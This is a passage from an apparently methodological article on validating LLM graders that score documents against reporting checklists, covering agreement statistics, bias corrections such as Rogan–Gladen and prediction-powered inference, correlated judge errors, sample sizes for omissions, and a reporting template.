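Kappa equals J when the grader marks as many items satisfied as the human does. When the totals differ, kappa and J can rank graders differently. GPT-4o overtook GPT-5 on kappa when their PRISMA error rates were applied to a checklist with 93% prevalence, but J stays at 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5 at any prevalence, as long as their error rates don't change.

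Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds in *Balanced Accuracy* that researchers should choose LLM judges by balanced accuracy, which ranks them exactly as J does. They want a measure that doesn't depend on prevalence, stays the same if the two labels are swapped, and gives both kinds of case equal weight. In one of their examples, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. Judge A catches 63 and wrongly flags 133 clean responses, while Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B scores higher on accuracy (90% to 85%), F1, macro F1 and kappa (0.42 to 0.38, calculated from the published counts). Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

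Whether A is better depends on how serious a missed violation is compared with an invented one. Balanced accuracy sets this weighting by the ratio of satisfied to violated items. The example checklist has 13 times as many satisfied items, so one overlooked omission counts as much as 13 invented ones. An auditor might agree with that weighting, but it doesn't come from anyone's judgment of how serious the errors are.

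Collot and colleagues also tested the idea in 100,000 simulated scenarios where the task was to pick which of three judges best ranked five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy gave the right judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's rates at random between 0 and 1, so many judges were worse than guessing, and it didn't include kappa or phi.

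Phi would have been a serious alternative to J. J determines how large a true difference between two models looks in a judge's scores, but detecting that difference also depends on how noisy the scores are. In another example from Collot and colleagues, 200 of 1,000 responses contain a violation. Judge A catches 50 of them with 20 false alarms (J = 0.225), and Judge B catches 40 with none (J = 0.20). Balanced accuracy favours A. But B flags fewer responses, so its flag rate varies less between samples, and its signal-to-noise ratio, J divided by the standard deviation of a single verdict, is 1.02, compared with 0.88 for A. Phi also ranks B higher, at 0.41 to 0.35. Collot and colleagues recommend looking at the separate error rates alongside the summary, and for an audit it is better to publish those rates.

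### How low specificity compresses scores

A grader's average score for a set of documents comes from satisfied items that it passes and omissions that it overlooks. If θ is the true share of satisfied items, the expected score p is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

This is a straight line with slope J. The table applies it to the LLM grader and to a better one.

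| Items truly satisfied | Score from the LLM grader | Score from a grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| 93% | 95.0% | 88.7% |
| 70% | 89.2% | 68.0% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| 0% | 71.4% | 5.0% |

The LLM grader can only give average scores between 71% and 97%. If one set of documents satisfies 93% of items and another satisfies 70%, their average scores differ by only about 6 points, which is the true 23-point gap multiplied by J. A reader of the published scores would conclude that the two sets are about equally complete. If a regulator set a pass mark of 90%, a developer could expect to reach it by satisfying 73% of the items.

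The better grader scores the best documents lower than the LLM grader does. For documents with a true rate of 93%, it gives 88.7%, which is further from the truth than the LLM grader's 95.0%. A grader's average score can therefore be close to the human average on a validation sample even if the grader is nearly useless for telling documents apart. The LLM grader's score is exactly right only at a true rate of about 96%, where its two kinds of error cancel.

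### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Because the distortion is a straight line, an auditor who knows the error rates can undo it by solving for θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

For a raw score of 89.2%, the formula gives (0.892 + 0.286 − 1) / 0.2535 = 0.70. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

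Nobody knows the error rates exactly, so Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about them. Suppose the LLM grades n new verdicts, and a human-graded calibration set contains m₁ satisfied items and m₀ omissions, from which the auditor estimates the sensitivity q₁ and the specificity q₀. The approximate standard error of the corrected score is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J

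The terms under the root are the uncertainty in the raw score, the specificity and the sensitivity. Dividing by J magnifies all of them, here about fourfold. To compute the interval, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

Suppose the 1,000-verdict table is the calibration set and the LLM then passes 89.2% of 10,000 verdicts on new documents. The corrected score is about 70%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 83%. Around 90% of the variance comes from the specificity, which is estimated from only 70 omissions, so having the LLM grade more documents would barely narrow the interval. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would run from 88.6% to 89.8%, far above the corrected score. In simulations with 200 calibration items, Lee and colleagues found that their intervals contained the true value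 about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did except at a few true scores where the bias was small.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by J, so it breaks down for a grader that barely distinguishes satisfied items from omissions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes a judge better than random guessing. On the 13 PRISMA items where Qwen3-Max answered "yes" for every review, J is zero. The scores on those items cannot be corrected, because answers that are always "yes" contain no information about omissions.

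A J that is low but not zero is more dangerous, since the formula still returns a number. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw judge scores put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The correction made the error much larger, and its interval wrongly ruled out a Gemma lead. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

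Fiedler recommends checking J for each model and the difference in J between them before sharing one set of error rates. For an audit, that means checking them for each developer. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the error rates are safe to share. On mathematics questions, the difference in J wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero and the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, yet the shared correction produced a "significant" gap of 9 points.

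Error rates also vary by item, as Qwen3-Max's did on PRISMA, so a grader's specificity on a new collection depends on which items the authors left out. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates within groups of similar cases, correcting each group's score and then averaging the results. This works with a few large groups, but three or four omissions per item are too few to do it item by item.

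Developers can also change the error rates by tailoring their documents to the grader. Suppose a developer learns that a sentence or two on each topic usually satisfies the LLM, even when most of the required detail is missing. If the grader's specificity on that developer's documents falls from 29% to 10%, documents that truly satisfy 70% of items get a raw score of 94.7%. Correcting this score with the old specificity gives 92%, so the developer appears to have improved by 22 points without disclosing anything more. Detecting the change would require new human verdicts on the developer's current documents.

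### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses such verdicts directly. Humans grade a random sample of the collection, the LLM grades all of it, and the auditor subtracts the LLM's average error in the sample from its overall score:

θ = LLM's score on the rest − (LLM's score on the sample − human score on the sample)

This requires no assumption about how the LLM errs. Its mistakes can vary by item or developer, or result from deliberate gaming, as long as the humans grade a random sample of the collection in question. A variant called PPI++ starts from the human score and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the LLM's two scores. The fraction shrinks towards zero if the LLM is uninformative.

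PPI can give a wrong score when the calibration documents come from a different collection. In the running example, the LLM's score is 95% and the human's is 93%, so PPI subtracts two percentage points. On another collection, where the LLM's raw score is 89.2% and the true score is 70%, PPI gives 87.2% and PPI++ gives about 91%. Rogan–Gladen recovers the 70% because it assumes that the LLM's error rates, rather than its average error, are the same in both collections. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

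Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prefer PPI++ in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that even plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the human verdicts are a random sample of the same collection. They tested the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini as judges and 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals for a win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

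Their variance formulas also show what an LLM grader adds to a single audit. The table assumes 93% prevalence, 1,000 randomly chosen human verdicts and unlimited LLM verdicts, and it treats the verdicts as independent.

| Method | 95% margin with the example's LLM grader | 95% margin with a grader at 95% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | ±1.6 points | ±1.6 points |
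| PPI | ±1.7 points | ±1.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.5 points | ±1.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.1 points | ±1.5 points |

With the LLM grader from the example, plain PPI and Rogan–Gladen are both worse than using the human verdicts alone. PPI++ helps about as much as another 100 human verdicts would. It removes a fraction phi² of the variance, which is 9% here because phi is 0.297.

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is better than human grading alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 87% when 70% of items are satisfied, and about 94.5% when 93% are. They report that none of the judges they evaluated on the Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough for the correction to be the better choice. Checking a report against a checklist may well be easier than predicting which answer people prefer, so checklist graders could reach that accuracy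 sooner.

For a single audit of one collection, PPI++ with a random sample of human verdicts is the safer choice. Rogan–Gladen is attractive when an auditor wants to calibrate once and grade new documents every month without new human verdicts, but this is also when outdated error rates do the most harm.

### When the human reference is wrong

All of these corrections treat the human's verdicts as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) objects that sensitivity and specificity measured against an imperfect human describe agreement with that human rather than accuracy.

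On a checklist where most items are satisfied, errors in the human grades distort almost entirely the LLM's measured specificity. Suppose a human and an LLM each judge 95% of satisfied items and 95% of omissions correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Among 1,000 items with 70 true omissions, the human records about 113 omissions, of which about 47 are mistakes. The LLM flags about 66 of the 113, so its measured specificity is 58% instead of 95%. If half the items were omissions, it would be 90%. J is attractive because it doesn't depend on prevalence, but this is true only when the reference grades contain no errors.

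If the human's error rates are known and the two graders err independently, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows how to recover the LLM's true rates with matrix algebra. Independence is a strong assumption, because the graders may both miss an obscure sentence in an appendix, and such shared mistakes make the LLM look better than it is. A simpler safeguard is to have a second human grade the same documents separately and measure that person against the same reference. In the example above, a second human as skilled as the first would also appear to have a specificity of 58%, which gives a baseline for judging the LLM's figure.

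#### Items with more than one defensible verdict

Graders can disagree without either being mistaken if more than one verdict is defensible, as when a cohort study reports only how many participants dropped out. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. When graders must choose a single verdict, a human may settle such a case one way and an LLM the other, and the disagreement then counts as an error in the validation study.

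Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial LLMs, judges chosen by their agreement with single forced verdicts performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen with the multiple-verdict method. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that forced choices don't contain enough information to reconstruct which verdicts a rater would have accepted, even if the rater never makes a careless mistake. As an easy remedy, it suggests adding a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable. In its simulations, one rating per item with that option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

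This could raise the detection rate of the example's LLM grader. If the human would have accepted "satisfied" for 30 of the 50 omissions the LLM passed, and for none of the 20 it flagged, the LLM caught 20 of the 40 clear omissions, or 50% rather than 29%. But the objection doesn't hold where a rule already settles the case. RCTBench counted incomplete reporting as non-compliant, so a grader that accepts a partial answer under that rule is wrong. If a more precise rule would settle a borderline case, the auditor should apply it before calling the item indeterminate.

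#### Leniency or noise?

A human and an LLM might also disagree because one is consistently stricter, which is easier to fix than erratic grading. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, separate the two with Bayesian regression models. Each score depends on who graded it, which item it concerns and, if the data support it, an interaction between them. For yes-or-no verdicts, a simple version is

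log-odds of "satisfied" = baseline + grader effect + item effect + grader-by-item effect

The grader effect measures general leniency, and the interaction shows whether a grader is unusually lenient on particular items. The model gives a range of plausible values for each effect. Its hierarchical form also pools information across graders of the same type, which helps when some of them have done little grading.

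Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with simulated 1-to-10 scores whose Krippendorff's alpha is below zero. In the model, most of the disagreement comes from humans consistently scoring higher than the LLMs, and alpha rises substantially when Dubois and colleagues remove that difference. Alpha alone couldn't have distinguished this consistent difference from random grading. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* adds that researchers can assess the graders and answer their main question in the same analysis. An audit comparing developers could therefore include an interaction between grader and developer to check whether graders are more lenient toward some developers than others.

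These models describe how graders differ but can't determine who is right, and a small grader effect isn't reassuring on its own. In the example, the LLM marks 95% of items satisfied and the human 93%, a small difference in leniency. But the human passed 30 of the 50 items that the LLM marked unsatisfied. A grader that differed from the human only in being more lenient would have passed all 30, and making the LLM stricter wouldn't remove these disagreements.

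### Why several LLMs can agree and be wrong

An LLM grader can be validated against other LLMs instead of human verdicts, which are expensive and fallible, but LLMs often make the same mistakes. Two graders who are both wrong about a yes-or-no item always agree on it, so their agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that they err on different items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong, and more accurate models agreed more on such questions. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

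Researchers often express shared errors as an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLMs from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human annotators as the reference. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The same calculation for human annotators gave the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators across the study's three datasets, so people shared fewer of their errors.

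Stronger models don't solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much independent information as 1.4 independent judges. Ten prompt-and-model combinations from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, although they were far less accurate. Models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from the same one, so picking one model from each company does little to prevent shared errors. The effective number of judges doesn't predict accuracy, and the three strong models' majority vote was still the most accurate of any group, at 93.3%.

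On a checklist, majority voting can catch fewer omissions than a single grader, even if the graders' errors are independent. Suppose three LLMs each have the example grader's error rates and the majority decides. The panel catches an omission only if at least two of them flag it, which happens for 20% of omissions, while each LLM alone catches 29%. The panel also passes 99.7% of satisfied items, which brings it closer to the always-yes grader. If the three LLMs that vote in *AI Transparency Atlas* are lenient, voting will make its scores even more lenient.

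If one LLM's objection were enough to mark an item as unsatisfied, the same panel would catch 64% of omissions and wrongly flag 87 of the 930 satisfied items. That gain in detection disappears if the LLMs all miss the same omissions. For example, if all three miss the same 50 of 70 omissions, the panel will catch 20 under either rule.

Some statistical models estimate error rates from repeated LLM verdicts without human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) presents one that allows for correlation between an LLM's repeated verdicts. It is cheaper than methods based on a random sample of human labels but, as the paper acknowledges, more exposed to bias if its assumptions about how the LLM errs are wrong. If an LLM passes the same incomplete answer every time, its verdicts look just like those on an item that is truly satisfied.

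## How to design and report a validation study

A validation study needs enough human verdicts of "not satisfied" to test whether the LLM grader catches omissions. When most checklist items are satisfied, even hundreds of human verdicts may include too few of these.

### How many omissions a study needs

Suppose an auditor validates an LLM grader on 17 documents and 22 items. That gives 374 pairs of verdicts. If the human marks 5% of the items unsatisfied, only about 19 pairs bear on specificity. If the LLM catches half of those omissions, the 95% margin of error is

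1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 19) = 0.22

so the true specificity could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. The other 355 pairs don't narrow this range, because they show only how often the LLM passes satisfied items. If it passes 95% of them, the margin on that figure is about ±2 points.

Even a perfect result is weak evidence when omissions are few. A grader that catches 86% of omissions in the long run would catch all 20 in a sample of 20 about 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% lower bound for a perfect score on 20 omissions is only 86%. If a grader catches all n omissions, the bound is 0.05^(1/n).

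| Omissions in the sample | Margin if the grader catches half | Lower bound if it catches all | Verdicts needed at 95% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 86% | 400 |
| 59 | ±13 points | 95% | 1,180 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 97% | 2,000 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 99% | 8,000 |

Most agreement studies are much smaller than this. *A descriptive study of samples sizes used in agreement studies*, a review of clinical research, found a median sample of 119 for categorical outcomes, and only a third of the papers justified their sample size. With 93% of items satisfied, 119 verdicts would include about eight omissions. Results for single items are even less certain. If a grader catches all three omissions on an item, the lower confidence bound on the share of omissions it catches is 37%.

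AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* argues that nobody can plan a study around kappa, because with two raters some pattern of ratings always gives a standard error above 0.3, however many subjects the study includes. This happens because the rare verdict occurs too few times. If both graders flag one omission and only one of them flags a second, the usual approximation gives kappa a standard error of about 0.31, whether there are a thousand satisfied items or a million. An auditor can still plan around kappa by setting a target number of omissions instead of a target number of verdicts. AgreeStat recommends considering AC1 instead, but AC1 is stable here because two omissions hardly affect it.

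### Sampling more documents that are likely to have gaps

If documents are plentiful, the simplest solution is to keep grading random ones until the humans have found the planned number of omissions. If 93% of items are satisfied, finding 100 omissions takes about 71 documents with 20 items each. If that takes too much grading, the auditor can include more documents that probably have omissions and weight the results to match the real mix of documents.

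Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, wanted to know how well pathologists agree on breast biopsies, but two of the hardest diagnoses are uncommon. So they drew a sample from 19,498 eligible biopsies that included extra cases of those two diagnoses, using the original pathologist's diagnosis as a guide, and planned to adjust for the real frequencies in the analysis.

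Nobody knows where the omissions are before grading starts, so an auditor needs something that predicts where they are likely to be. This might be scores from an earlier audit, or whether a journal requires authors to submit a checklist. The LLM's own verdicts can also be used, provided that humans grade a random sample of the items it passed. If humans graded only the items it flagged, they would never see an omission it missed, and its specificity (the share of omissions it flags) would appear to be 100%.

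Weighting can reduce precision by more than the extra omissions increase it. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents with 20 items each. 800 documents are well reported and satisfy 97% of items, and 200 are poorly reported and satisfy 77%, so overall prevalence is 93%. The LLM catches 20% of omissions in the well-reported documents and 33% in the others, or 29% overall, as in the running example. The auditor can have humans grade at most 50 documents.

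| Well reported / poorly reported | Omissions in the sample | Margin on the weighted specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 10 (the real mix) | 70 | ±10.5 points |
| 25 / 25 | 130 | ±8.9 points |
| 10 / 40 | 190 | ±11.8 points |

In the half-and-half sample, the LLM catches 3 of 15 omissions in well-reported documents and 38 of 115 in poorly reported ones. The raw rate is 41 out of 130, or 32%. But the full collection has 480 omissions in well-reported documents and 920 in the others, so the weighted rate is

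(480 × 3/15 + 920 × 38/115) / 1,400 = 29%

The sample with 40 poorly reported documents contains the most omissions but has the widest margin of error, because its ten well-reported documents contain only six omissions, which have to represent 480, a third of all omissions in the collection. An auditor could skip the weights if the LLM caught omissions equally often in both groups, but assuming so is risky, since *Autorubric* found that LLM judges agreed with each other less on reports from a stronger system.

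Prevalence, percent agreement and kappa need the same weighting. Without it, the half-and-half sample would have a prevalence of 87%. Oster and colleagues also warn that clinicians may answer differently when they know they are taking a test. Human graders can notice an unusual mix of documents, so they shouldn't know which group a document came from. The mix can't affect an LLM that grades each document in a separate prompt.

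### Deleting passages to create omissions

An auditor can also take documents that satisfy an item, delete the passage that satisfies it, and check whether the LLM's verdict changes. This lets the auditor choose which items to test and create as many omissions as the budget allows. The intact documents serve as controls. If the LLM marks an item unsatisfied in 40% of the edited documents and 30% of the intact ones, the deletions account for only ten percentage points of the apparent 40% detection rate.

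Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built such a test from medical consultation notes. All 98 reference notes they audited had at least one material discrepancy with the consultation transcript, so they couldn't assume the notes were complete and repaired them before editing. Deleting a fact was also difficult, because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 failed verification, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

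Research papers and model reports repeat facts in abstracts, tables and appendices, so a fact deleted in one place may still appear in another. A human therefore has to regrade each edited document to confirm that the item is now unsatisfied. Discarding the failed deletions biases the test, because the remaining cases mainly involve facts stated only once.

Fox and colleagues tested eight LLM judge designs, measuring how reliably each scored a flawed note below the intact version. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Checklist graders would probably do better on omissions, because a checklist tells them what to look for, while these judges had to notice that something was missing. Detection improved when the judging method first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against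 the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission.

Artificial deletions may also be easier to spot than real omissions. Real reports often cover a topic with a vague sentence, such as "We accounted for loss to follow-up", and an LLM that notices a missing topic may still accept a vague sentence. An auditor can test this by replacing some passages with vague sentences instead of deleting them. Clumsy edits also leave clues. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can identify text removed from a document, found that visible placeholders at the gaps substantially improved performance. An empty heading or a jump in numbering might have a similar effect. *AbsenceBench* also found that fewer omissions made the task harder, so deleting ten passages from one document could be an easier test than deleting one.

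Researchers should report detection rates for created and natural omissions separately. When Fox and colleagues moved from their benchmark to notes generated by commercial products, none of the judges' score thresholds carried over.

### Human verdicts before LLM verdicts

Human graders should finish their verdicts before anyone shows them the LLM's, because a persuasive explanation from the LLM can sway them. In Oster and colleagues' study, three experts each graded every case without seeing the others' assessments, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. A validation study needs the independent verdicts to measure human agreement and the consensus verdicts to serve as the reference. The experts also recorded whether each case was borderline and how difficult it was. In an audit, such notes would show which items have more than one defensible verdict before the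 LLM's answers could influence anyone.

Rechecking only the disagreements inflates agreement. Suppose the human reconsiders the 80 disagreements in the running example and sides with the LLM on 30 of them. Agreement rises from 92% to 95%, but nobody has rechecked the 900 items that both graders passed, where both may have overlooked some omissions. A fair recheck includes a random sample of the items they agreed on and hides the LLM's verdicts from the human.

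### Repeated runs and separate tuning documents

A single run can't show how much an LLM's verdicts vary. Anand found that fewer than one in four of 628 papers stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. Repeating the evaluation isn't always enough. In Anand's own experiment, the identification numbers attached to the replies revealed that the service relaying requests to the models had returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Repeats are needed even when an LLM's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that outputs can still vary at that setting.

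Running the LLM more than once doesn't add omissions to the sample. In the running example, five runs would produce 350 verdicts on the same 70 omissions, and if the LLM caught the same 20 each time, the extra runs wouldn't narrow the margin of error at all. Combining runs also creates a different grader, so an auditor who validates the majority verdict of five runs has to use the majority verdict of five runs in the audit as well.

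Anand shows that when a single judge scores several systems, adding test items doesn't reduce the error that comes from the judge favouring particular systems. By the same logic, an LLM that is lenient towards one developer will still be lenient after grading a thousand of that developer's documents.

Auditors usually adjust the prompt before settling on a grader, and they need to do this on documents that are not in the final test. NAAIMES calls failing to separate tuning data from test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. In the running example, that would leave only 14 to 21 omissions for the evaluation, with a margin on specificity of ±19 to ±24 points. NAAIMES adds that absolute size matters more than the percentages, so on a lopsided checklist the auditor should first set aside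 enough omissions for the final test.

Tuning a grader on created omissions calls for caution, even though they are easy to produce. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of building LLM graders and found that automatic prompt optimisation often introduced noise or overfitted the synthetic data used to guide it. A single clear rubric worked best.

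### Resampling by document

All the margins so far treat verdicts as independent, but errors tend to cluster within documents. If an LLM mistakes a cohort study for a cross-sectional survey, or never receives the appendix, it will probably get several items wrong at once. Suppose the 70 omissions in the running example come from 14 documents with five each, and the LLM's results on two omissions in the same document have a correlation of 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of

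1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

and the 70 omissions carry as much information as 32 independent ones. The margin on specificity widens from ±11 to ±16 points.

Auditors don't have to estimate that correlation. They can use a *cluster bootstrap*, which Rao and Callison-Burch recommend over resampling single verdicts:

1. Draw 50 documents at random from the 50 in the study, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
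2. Keep every verdict on each document drawn, and recalculate specificity, kappa and any other statistic.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Resampling whole documents keeps each document's items together, so the interval reflects errors that occur together. Fox and colleagues resampled whole consultations for the same reason. If an audit covers several documents from each developer, the developer may be the better unit to resample. With only three developers, however, no interval will give much information about a fourth.

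If a grader catches every omission, the bootstrap shows no uncertainty, because every resample also gives 100%. The one-sided 95% lower bound, 0.05^(1/n), is more informative in this case, where n is the number of omissions. If errors cluster strongly within documents, the number of documents is a cautious choice of n.

### Landis and Koch's labels

Many papers translate a coefficient into words using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). The scale calls kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced these labels to discuss one example consistently, and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". In that example, two neurologists sorted patients into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. They chose the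 same grade for 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 48% of 69 in New Orleans.

Labels for kappa values, such as "substantial", don't account for prevalence or for how the verdicts will be used. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics teaching page, points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. It also reproduces a later version of the scale that replaces "substantial" with "good" and "almost perfect" with "very good".

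Applying the scale to AC1 is worse, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa on the same data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of raters had "moderate" agreement by kappa (0.565) but "substantial" agreement by AC1 (0.757). Vach and Gerke give a more extreme example, in which two raters each answer "yes" in 90% of cases and disagree as often as those totals allow. Their kappa is −0.11, but their AC1 is 0.76, which would still count as "substantial" agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also calls applying these labels to AC1 inappropriate.

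Gwet accepts the scale but wants the labels to reflect the precision of the estimate. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* reports a simulation in which the usual approach labelled purely random ratings "excellent". Gwet instead chooses the highest label that the true coefficient reaches with a probability above 95%. In the running example, kappa is 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.06 if we treat verdicts as independent. The true value has about a 94.5% probability of exceeding 0.20, so the label drops from "fair" to "slight". This method accounts for small samples, but it would still label the LLM grader's AC1 of 0.91 "almost perfect".

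It is better to decide which error rates are acceptable before the study begins. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a grader catches at least 90% of omissions, an auditor needs a sample containing at least 29 omissions, even if the grader catches them all.

### What existing guidance covers

Kottner, Audigé and colleagues published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) in 2011. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) lists the 15 items. Oster and colleagues found the guidelines very useful but suggested adding a description of the population from which the cases came and a definition of the reference standard, both of which an LLM validation study needs.

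Rao and Callison-Burch wrote their eleven recommendations specifically for LLM judges. The NAAIMES guidance is the network's first best-practice document. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates it to 24 July. The guidance is about testing what AI models can do, not auditing documents, but its advice on validating LLM judges applies to both.

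| | GRRAS | Rao and Callison-Burch | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Explain its size and how it was chosen | Not covered | Representative, with a power analysis where possible |
| Independent ratings | State whether graders worked independently | Not covered | Not covered |
| Full table of paired verdicts | Detailed results "if possible" | Yes, or at least precision and recall | Not covered |
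| Uncertainty | Yes | In the text, but not in the list | Yes |
| Repeated runs | State the number | Not covered | Yes |
| Separate tuning data | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |
| Number of omissions | Not covered | Implied by the full table | Not covered |

The three documents complement each other well, but none sets a minimum number of omissions. The NAAIMES advice to validate LLM judges on a "representative sample" could mislead auditors, because a representative sample contains few omissions when most items are satisfied. A deliberately unrepresentative sample with known sampling weights can serve the same purpose with fewer documents. NAAIMES also excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all of its advice and still present 92% agreement as proof that a grader works. STREAM's criterion on automated graders has the same gap.

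Most of these choices have to be made before the write-up. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* recommends settling the type of agreement, the population of raters and the statistical analysis before data collection begins. For instance, the verdicts human graders gave before a discussion can't be recovered later if nobody saved them.

### A reporting template

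The template below is filled in for the 1,000-verdict table. The running example has no second human grader and no results for individual items, so those two rows use invented figures that fit the totals. The intervals are computed as if verdicts were independent, whereas a real study would compute them by resampling whole documents.

| What to report | Running example |
|---|---|
| Sample | 50 documents, 20 items each, 1,000 pairs of verdicts, 70 omissions |
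| Full table | Both satisfied: 900. Only the human satisfied: 30. Only the LLM satisfied: 50. Neither satisfied: 20 |
| Prevalence | 93% by the human, 95% by the LLM |
| Overall agreement | 92% (90% to 94%); kappa 0.29 (0.18 to 0.40) |
| Agreement per item, with counts | Study objectives: no omissions by either grader, agreement 100%, kappa undefined. Loss to follow-up: human 16 omissions, LLM 8, both 4, agreement 68%, kappa 0.15. And so on for the other 18 items |
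| Sensitivity | 900 of 930 satisfied items passed, 97% (95% to 98%) |
| Specificity | 20 of 70 omissions caught, 29% (19% to 40%) |
| Always-yes grader | Agreement 93%, kappa 0, no omissions caught |
| Second human, same items and same reference | Agreement 95%, kappa 0.65, 904 of 930 satisfied items passed, 49 of 70 omissions caught, 70% (58% to 79%) |

The study should also report the model version, the prompt, the number of runs, and how many verdicts changed between runs. In this example, the second human agrees with the reference only three percentage points more often than the LLM, but catches 49 omissions compared with the LLM's 20.
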